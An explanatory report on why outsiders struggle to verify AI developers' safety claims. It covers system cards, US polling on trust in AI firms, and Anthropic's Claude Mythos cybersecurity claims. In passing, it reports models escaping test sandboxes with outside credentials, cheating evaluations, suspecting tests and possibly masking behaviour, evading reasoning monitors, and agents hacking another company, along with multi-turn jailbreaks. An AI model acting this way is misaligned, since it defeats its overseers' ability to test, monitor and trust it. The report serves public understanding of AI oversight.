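# Trust in AI companies' safety claims, and how contested announcements wear it down

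## What is a safety claim, and why can outsiders rarely check one?

A safety claim is a public statement by a company that builds advanced AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, about how dangerous its models are, how well it controls the danger, or what it will do if the danger grows. A capability claim is narrower, covering only what a model can do. Governments, customers and journalists rely on safety claims when they decide how to treat a new model, but few of them can test one. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, reported that the company's internal metrics had revealed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development work.

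The sentence concerns the use of AI to build better AI, which Anthropic tracks as a separate risk. Models that speed up the development of their successors could leave people less time to notice and fix dangers. To check the claim, a reader would need to know whether the measures count code written, experiments finished or discoveries made. The reader would also need the measurements over time and a rule for how long an acceleration must last before it is "sustained". "Attributable" is the hardest word to check. Suppose a company produces twice as much research as a year earlier, with one and a half times the staff. If output rises in step with staff, AI explains a factor of only about 1.3 (2 divided by 1.5). If the new staff have added little so far, AI explains nearly all of the doubling. Someone inside the company has to choose between these explanations.

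Some weeks later METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it does not refute the September sentence. But with a central figure just under 2 and an upper figure well above it, the estimate cannot settle which side of 2 the company is on. Thezvi argued that Anthropic should not have sounded confident about this when it released its next model.

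### The documents and practices involved

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October 2026 update, covers topics including hallucinations, health advice and whether the models obey restrictions. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

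Restricted access means offering a model only to chosen organisations or vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas.

In a third-party evaluation, a body the developer does not control tests a model or the developer's practices. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

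### Four kinds of statement

Safety claims fail in different ways, although people argue about them as if they were all alike. It helps to ask what evidence would show each one to be false.

One kind of safety claim is that a model is dangerous. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A controlled trial could provide evidence against that judgment if novices given the model got no further than novices with only ordinary sources. A single outsider's failed attempt is much weaker evidence, since better prompts or tools might bring out abilities that person missed.

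The claim "This model is safe enough to release" combines a fact with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a model's test score, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough or its safeguards are adequate, and uses "safety claim" only for the normative kind. The Mythos 5.2 release included both kinds. Anthropic reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, which someone with the model, the list and the test procedure could check by rerunning the test. Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. A disaster would not strictly refute that rating, because unlikely things do happen, nor would a year without one confirm it.

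Careful wording can make such a claim even harder to check. Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. If an outsider later found a critical-severity one, the model would be less safe than hoped, but Anthropic's statement about what it had found would still be true.

A promise of the form "we will do X if Y happens" can be broken only once Y has happened. The company usually decides whether Y has happened, and it can also redefine Y. The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to Anthropic's policy. A new threshold may correct a bad one or avoid an awkward one, and readers need to compare the two wordings to tell which. A vague threshold has the same effect as a rewritten one. In a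 biology exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet Anthropic did not place the new model over its threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agreed with that decision but still wanted to know what number would have changed it.

When a company says "we held this back for safety", outsiders can see that it held the model back, but the claim is also about its motive. The claim is false if the company would have done the same without the danger, for example because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everybody or wanted the publicity. Internal records or testimony could show this directly. Without them, outsiders can ask whether the restriction fits the danger. Help Net Security reported that businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning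 product, Claude Security, without joining the programme that vets cybersecurity users. That makes sense on safety grounds if the product limits what users can get the model to do, but it also makes commercial sense.

### What a check would need

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five main types and list what an independent researcher would need to evaluate each. The example statements in the table do not come from particular companies. HarmBench is a test made up of harmful requests, and a red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

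| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench | The prompts, the judging procedure, the exact model version, the scoring rules | The prompts, the instructions to raters, the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers in training, the evaluation pipeline, the base model | The reward model and the pipeline, almost always |
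| Red-team summary | An external red team found no added help with mass-casualty weapons above the threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, the scope of the test set | The protocol and the reason for the threshold, almost always |
| Controllability | Training on written principles yields refusals on 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the text of the principles, the scoring rules, the model version | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
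| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring criteria, the raters' qualifications | A precise method, independent access, testers from outside the company |

The most consequential statements in the table are also the worst documented, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call an evidential inversion. For a standard image-recognition benchmark, researchers publish the code, the trained model and a fixed test set, but a red-team finding about weapons usually comes as a few paragraphs of prose. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of a developer's overall conclusion about systemic risk as "near zero".

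These grades are the authors' own, in a paper that argues for a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so they deserve some caution. A separate measurement cited in the paper, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, is consistent with them. In the index, compiled by Stanford researchers, developers averaged 40 points out of 100, and six major developers scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models.

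A complete set of artefacts would still show only that a developer had reported its test correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic itself published a paper arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can start innocently, shift the context over many turns and get an answer that the model would have refused at the start. The test behind the 94% figure would miss this even if outsiders could reproduce the result.

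### Why checking fails

The most obvious obstacle is access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Such assessments can be informative. The startup Gray Swan, which pays for its own public assessments, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated its way to a high score in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, against 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But no test of a public product shows what the model does with its safeguards off, how staff use unreleased models, or whether the company left out the tests that went badly. When developers do let testers in, Brundage and colleagues note, they use custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers can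 influence the timing and scope of the tests and the publication of the results. Testers may also receive a different version from the one released. METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

A good score on an unpublished test set may reflect memory if the questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. An outsider can rule this out only by comparing the test set with the training data, and the Transparency Index found no major developer that adequately disclosed the overlap. Comparisons between companies' scores are even less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work on attack success rates (the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards), which found that differences between systems often come from how researchers measured the rates rather than from how good the attacks were.

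Some of the missing material should stay unpublished. Prompts that draw weapons instructions out of a model are hazardous in themselves, and a list of working jailbreaks is useful to attackers. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a hazard or an embarrassment. Material that is too dangerous to publish may still be safe for some people to see. Medical ethics boards look at patients' records without releasing them, and Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something comparable for AI, though they accept that some live weapons tests may be too dangerous even for confidential review.

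The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how far voluntary openness currently goes. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute each carried out their own evaluation. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic had redacted key sections of its risk report, that the capability evaluations relied heavily on internal methods, and that third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. They chose this case because they regard it as the most cooperative disclosure regime now observable, so one unusually secretive company cannot explain these gaps.

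Even with full disclosure, outsiders would still struggle to check claims about harms that have not happened yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about the danger from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate that likelihood, so the argument relies on experiments, tests and experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

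Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. This awareness makes an otherwise impressive result harder to interpret. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training may well explain the whole drop, but part of it may come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting a test more often. The percentages can't separate the two explanations, and Anthropic, like outsiders, is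 partly unsure why the rate fell.

### A good whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists call products like this credence goods, an idea Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* to describe goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compare them with more familiar kinds of goods, such as clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which a drinker can judge by drinking it. After a car repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe two worries that remain after the customer has paid: that the expert charged for work never done, or did work that was never needed.

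Both worries apply to AI. A company may advertise safeguards that do little, or it may restrict a model to prevent a danger that never existed. In either case, the customer sees a model that has not caused a catastrophe. The comparison with a mechanic is imperfect, though, because a dishonest mechanic knows what condition the car is in, while an AI developer may honestly not know whether its model is dangerous or its safeguards work. Also, a car owner who trusts the wrong mechanic bears the consequences himself, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it.

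The theory also suggests that when people can't check advice, they reject good advice along with bad. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who recommends a treatment to a buyer, who can pay to verify the recommendation. When verification costs too much, buyers gain nothing from the market, because they protect themselves by turning down treatments they need. They do better at intermediate costs, where the expert can build credibility. (They also gain nothing when verification is free, because the expert charges them the full value of the treatment, but this reason is specific to markets with prices.) In AI, the equivalent of refusing a needed treatment is disbelieving a true warning.

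### Trust and trustworthiness

People who cannot check a claim must decide whether to trust whoever makes it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that trust matters because all guarantees are incomplete, and that we don't need it where we have proof. She separates trust, which is the audience's response, from trustworthiness, which is the quality in a person or institution that the audience has to judge. More trust is therefore not always better. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) cites Bernie Madoff, whose investors trusted him far too much. O'Neill wants people to place both trust and mistrust well, by judging honesty, competence and reliability.

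She also doubts that transparency is enough, since it only makes material public, and readers often lack the time or knowledge to assess it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* spends more than sixty pages on misalignment alone, but very few of the people the risk affects could tell whether the argument holds.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They name three grounds for trust. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a company may be excellent at building models and poor at containing them. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from its own profit. Integrity is the belief that it keeps to principles you find acceptable, which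 people judge partly by whether its actions match its words. The model describes trust between two specific parties in an organisation, not a public's view of an industry, so it serves here as a guide to what people are judging. It suggests why the four kinds of statement call for different evidence. Believing "We held this back for safety" depends on the company's benevolence, and believing a conditional promise depends on its integrity. Believing a verdict on how dangerous or safe a model is depends on the company's ability as well as its honesty.

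The three grounds can change independently. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A company that publishes its own failures and then raises its own risk estimate gives people some reason to credit its integrity. The same announcement is evidence against its ability, because the company had reached the earlier, lower estimate using the same kind of judgement. OpenAI drew a similarly divided response two months later. thezvi praised the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but complained in the same post that it seemed to have no plan for a model that was getting better, in some tests, at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

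## How much does the public trust AI developers, and what has changed it?

In American surveys during 2026, between 60% and 75% of people expressed little or no trust in AI companies, their leaders or the businesses that use the technology. These figures measure trust in O'Neill's sense, which is the audience's response, and not whether the companies deserve it.

Poll results differ partly because pollsters have asked about different things. In the Pew Research Center study *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about US companies that develop and use AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey run with Bentley University, covers any business that uses AI, from Anthropic to a bank with a chatbot. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about the leaders of AI companies, while an earlier release,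 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), includes a question about the information that AI produces. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI companies had done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The most recent figure, in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026), is about the leaders of technology companies in general. The local news site FingerLakes1.com gives that poll's sample and full answers in *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026).

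| What people judged | Survey | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that build AI | Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% not confident |
| Businesses that use AI | Gallup, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
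| Leaders of technology companies | Pew Research Center, 16–23 November, 1,754 adults | Confidence that they will act in the public's best interests | 33% a great deal or a fair amount, 67% little or none |
| AI companies' precautions | Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
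| AI output | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 March | How often people can trust information generated by AI | 21% almost always or mostly, 76% only sometimes or hardly ever |

The rows can't be read as a trend. The November question covered all technology companies and offered "a fair amount" of confidence as an answer, while the September question offered "some" trust, so the difference between 24% in September and 33% in November does not show that trust in leaders recovered.

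Pew's November survey is more useful for comparing groups because it asked the same question about each one. The question, published with an earlier round (Pew Research Center, 2026), was how much confidence people have in each group "to act in the best interests of the public". Three-quarters had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military, 71% in police officers, 52% in journalists and 38% in business leaders. Pew described the figure for technology leaders as lower than for the other groups, although elected officials were level with them at 32%. Pew asked separate random halves of the sample about business leaders and technology leaders. Each of those two figures has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the five-point gap between them is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

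None of these questions measures whether people believe a particular safety claim. But the Quinnipiac University Poll figures show that many people who distrust the leaders of AI companies still worry about the dangers of AI. In the September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of the sample must hold both views. Their concern may have come from researchers, journalists or films rather than from the companies.

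### Is "erosion" the right word?

Surveys only partly support the idea that public trust in AI was once higher and has since fallen, though commentators often describe it as eroding.

Gallup has the longest run of comparable survey data on trust. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement, but trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Both measures worsened in the last year but changed little between 2023 and 2026.

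Among adults under 30, trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The share who think AI does more harm than good reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Subgroup figures rest on fewer interviews than national ones, so the size of the drop is less certain, but other pollsters also find young adults unusually negative. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 65% of under-30s thought AI was bad for society, compared with 57% of all adults.

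Distrust over whose interests AI developers represent seems to have grown mainly because people without a view formed a negative one. In April 2025 and again in March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share answering no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share saying they didn't know enough fell from 54% to 46%. The share answering yes was 5% both times, so there was very little trust to lose. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in several directions.

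Opinion of AI can also improve. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. In the ABC poll the same month, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. People can like a tool and still think it harms society. Wording also matters a great deal. In September, half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos survey were unsure or gave no answer about AI's effect on society, while almost everybody in the ABC poll picked a side.

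### Which changes could announcements explain?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, in April 2026. Much of the polling that people might cite as evidence of the announcement's effect was done before then. Gottfried and colleagues, for example, found that six in ten people lacked confidence in AI companies, but they did their interviews in February. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew figures cited by IPS Journal, a magazine on international politics.

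The best before-and-after comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the Mythos announcement. Over the next six months, people heard about Mythos, about OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked another company, and about calls from AI companies for a slower pace. In September the share was 53%. Opposite effects may have cancelled out, and the question measures expected harm in daily life, not trust in developers. Still, the share stopped rising just as the 2026 announcements began, which is evidence against the view that they turned the public against AI.

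Two other measures barely moved. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters and wordings differ, so this comparison is rough. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a closer comparison by Reuters and Ipsos, in which 62% of voters in October 2026 thought AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, even though warnings about this danger had multiplied between the two polls.

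Announcements may have contributed to some of the later changes. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who see AI as having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of human extinction, and 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But if the August sample was about the same size as September's, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The drop from 31% to 27% in Gallup's survey might also be partly a reaction to news in the spring, but Gallup's article does not give the interview dates. The same survey also recorded a sharp rise in worry about jobs, which is at least as good an explanation.

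The figure most directly about AI developers, the 74% who distrust their leaders, was measured only once, so it can't show a fall in trust. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of an announcement. To do that, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after the announcement, or show it to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers.

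Any one company's statement may also have only a small effect on public trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. Most people who heard of Mythos probably heard of it as news about "AI companies", from a firm whose product they had never used.

### What the distrust rests on

Surveys cover benevolence more than the other grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues identified. CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May and offered them a range of reasons why AI companies might be encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities chose giving the companies more power and replacing human workers. Smaller majorities chose scientific and medical progress and making everyday tasks easier. So most people see some good intentions in the companies, but more people see self-interested ones.

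In the summer of 2023, about half of American adults already doubted that AI developers would put safety first. GPT-4 had come out that spring, but most of the promises and disputes that people now argue about came later. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey from that summer in which 1,099 adults were asked whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and they report a mean of 3.19 with a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) of 2.40. With only three possible answers, those figures imply that roughly 49% said no, 29% were not sure and 22% said yes.

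Americans worry more about AI's effect on jobs than about more exotic dangers. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among under-30s the share rose from 62% to 75% in the same year that their trust in businesses fell by ten points. The two changes may be connected, although Gallup did not test this. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction.

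Safety claims can address only some of the public's concerns about AI. A system card might reassure a reader about weapons or jailbreaks, but it won't reassure someone who expects the product to work as advertised and take their job.

Most people don't expect the government to protect them either. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Two-thirds of people in the CBS poll thought government policy would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. People who distrust the government also seem to distrust the AI industry. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between trust in the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

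The same researchers found that, with demographics and the other kinds of trust held constant, people one standard deviation higher in trust of the industry were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support for slowing AI down. People one standard deviation higher in trust of the government were 0.23 standard deviations higher in support. Both relationships weakened but remained when the researchers also controlled for how risky people think AI is. A single survey can't establish that one attitude causes the other, but the pattern makes sense if people who trust the companies see less need for rules and people who trust the government think rules would work.

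Americans still support rules despite their low trust in both. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though the word "independent" may have increased support.

Figures from other countries loosely fit the idea that confidence in government matters. IPS Journal points to South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are much more excited about AI than Americans are. In each of those countries, at least half of respondents trust their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States, according to the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of trust in government from that of other differences from the United States, such as economic growth or how people expect to use AI.

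### Genetically modified food and vaccines

An IPS Journal article argues that public trust depends more on institutions than on knowledge, using two older technologies as evidence. Public confidence in biotechnology was high in the early 1990s, but by 2014 only 37% of Americans believed that genetically modified food was safe, and by 2020 only 27% did. In a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 88% of scientists thought it was safe. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The article argues that new scientific evidence explains little of that decline. Vaccine sceptics tend to believe that drug companies put profit before safety, that industry has captured the regulators and that nobody reports side effects honestly.

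Public trust in AI developers works much like public trust in vaccines. Most people cannot evaluate a clinical trial or a red-team report, so they consider who is in charge and what those people want. Vaccine sceptics' complaints are similar to what Americans tell pollsters about AI companies and the government.

Distrust of AI companies has more expert support than the rejection of genetically modified food did. The great majority of scientists disagreed with people who rejected the food, but many researchers, including some of the developers' own staff, doubt that AI developers have the danger under control. It would therefore be a mistake to treat distrust of AI companies as a failure of public understanding that better explanation would fix. The earlier cases show that mistaken distrust can persist, but they don't show whether distrust of AI companies is mistaken.

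### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had argued that Amodei's warnings were helping to fuel a backlash in the United States, especially against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei said his messages had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits. He did not think that warnings by him or any other AI leader were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI (Fortune, 2026). He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that go back decades, with AI only the latest case. He argued that "actually curing cancer" would help but a marketing campaign would not, because people hear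 the promise that AI will cure cancer as a deceptive cliché.

Amodei's diagnosis of general distrust has decent support. Technology leaders rank alongside elected officials in Pew's November figures, and trust in government and industry went together in 2023. The evidence on the warnings also partly supports him. If talk of catastrophe had turned the public against AI, fear of losing control of it should have grown between August 2025 and October 2026, and it did not. But worry about jobs, which AI leaders have also warned about, did grow. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* notes that Amodei himself predicted large losses of white-collar work, and that the industry sold AI to executives as a way to cut labour costs. Baker could therefore be right that warnings of unemployment turned people against AI, even if he is wrong about warnings of extinction,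 but no pollster has asked people whose words changed their minds.

TechRadar also objects that the public's suspicion is reasonable, given how much police, military and immigration authorities already use AI for surveillance. If so, there is less misunderstanding for good works to clear up than Amodei implies.

The remedy is the weakest part of his account. Vaccines worked as their makers promised, on an enormous scale, but confidence in them still fell when people stopped trusting the companies and regulators behind them. A cure for cancer would be good evidence of Anthropic's ability, but someone who thinks the company wants power, or that AI will take their job, could accept the cure and still think so.

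## What did Anthropic claim about Claude Mythos, and what did others confirm?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. It said it did not plan to release the model to the public because Mythos had become very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which use a flaw to crash a system or take control of it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that some of the news had already leaked when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post. The draft predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

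Anthropic gave chosen organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip companies (Broadcom and NVIDIA), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input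 and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

In June, Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. According to ForkLog, it offered Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing participants. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing participants into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

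### Ten claims

Anthropic made its claims about software flaws mainly in the Glasswing announcement and in a technical post by its researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The 244-page system card gives no count of newly discovered flaws, according to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, an article on a security blog that is very critical of Anthropic. The omission doesn't contradict Anthropic's count, which is its most famous number, but it means the count came only from two blog posts.

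The table summarizes the main claims. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. "Confirmed" means outsiders tested the claim, or something close to it, and got a matching result. "Partly confirmed" means their results support a narrower version of the claim. Most of the outside evidence dates from April to June 2026.

| Claim | Evidence Anthropic gave in April | Verdict |
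|---|---|---|
| Mythos found thousands of high-severity zero-days | Contractors' checks of 198 reports, extrapolated to the rest | Partly confirmed |
| It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser | A few examples in detail, most others withheld | Partly confirmed |
| It is far better than earlier models at finding flaws | Flaws that people and tools had missed for decades | Unconfirmed |
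| It is far better than earlier models at writing exploits | 181 working exploits for Firefox, compared with 2 from its predecessor | Confirmed |
| It outdoes all but the most skilled people | The same flaws and exploits | Partly confirmed |
| It works almost entirely without human steering | A description of how Anthropic ran the searches | Partly confirmed |
| People without security training can use it to write exploits | Anecdotes about Anthropic's engineers | Unconfirmed |
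| The skills emerged without specific training | Anthropic's word | Unconfirmed |
| Others will soon have models with similar skills | The pace of recent progress | Confirmed |
| The spread of such models could do severe harm | An argument from the skills above | Unconfirmed |

Outsiders have not clearly contradicted any of the ten, although some of them think Anthropic made the model sound more exceptional than it was.

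### How many of the "thousands" are real?

When Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, its contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings were similar, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The claim of thousands was therefore an extrapolation. The 198 reports may have been better than average, because Anthropic had a second Mythos agent screen out unimportant findings and sent human reviewers the most severe ones.

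Outsiders could examine very little of this. Developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document about the flaw. Any change to the document would produce a different string, so once Anthropic publishes it, readers can confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. The hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

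Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also argued that experts could not validate Anthropic's claims because it had not released the model, even in a limited way for independent evaluation. Ajder, another commentator in the same article, disagreed. He thought the claims were substantial and did not see the announcement as "security theatre". The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* excerpts the article.

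For Khlaaf's objection, the relevant false-positive rate is the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. (Statisticians usually use the term for the share of harmless items that a test flags.) Suppose scanner A reports 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are real, and scanner B reports 5,000, of which 500 are real. B's maker can advertise five times as many findings. But if an engineer needs two hours to check each report, A's users spend 2,000 hours to find 900 real flaws, or a little over two hours for each. B's users spend 10,000 hours to find 500, or 20 hours for each, so most software teams would be better off ignoring B.

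The 89% figure measures whether reviewers agreed about how bad a flaw was, so it doesn't supply the missing rate. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, made the related objection that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos had wrongly flagged sound code before any filtering. Carlini and colleagues did say that they had not yet met a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. They were looking there for errors in how a program uses memory, which an automatic tool can confirm by detecting them as they happen. Other kinds of flaw are harder to verify, so the FFmpeg result may not carry over to them.

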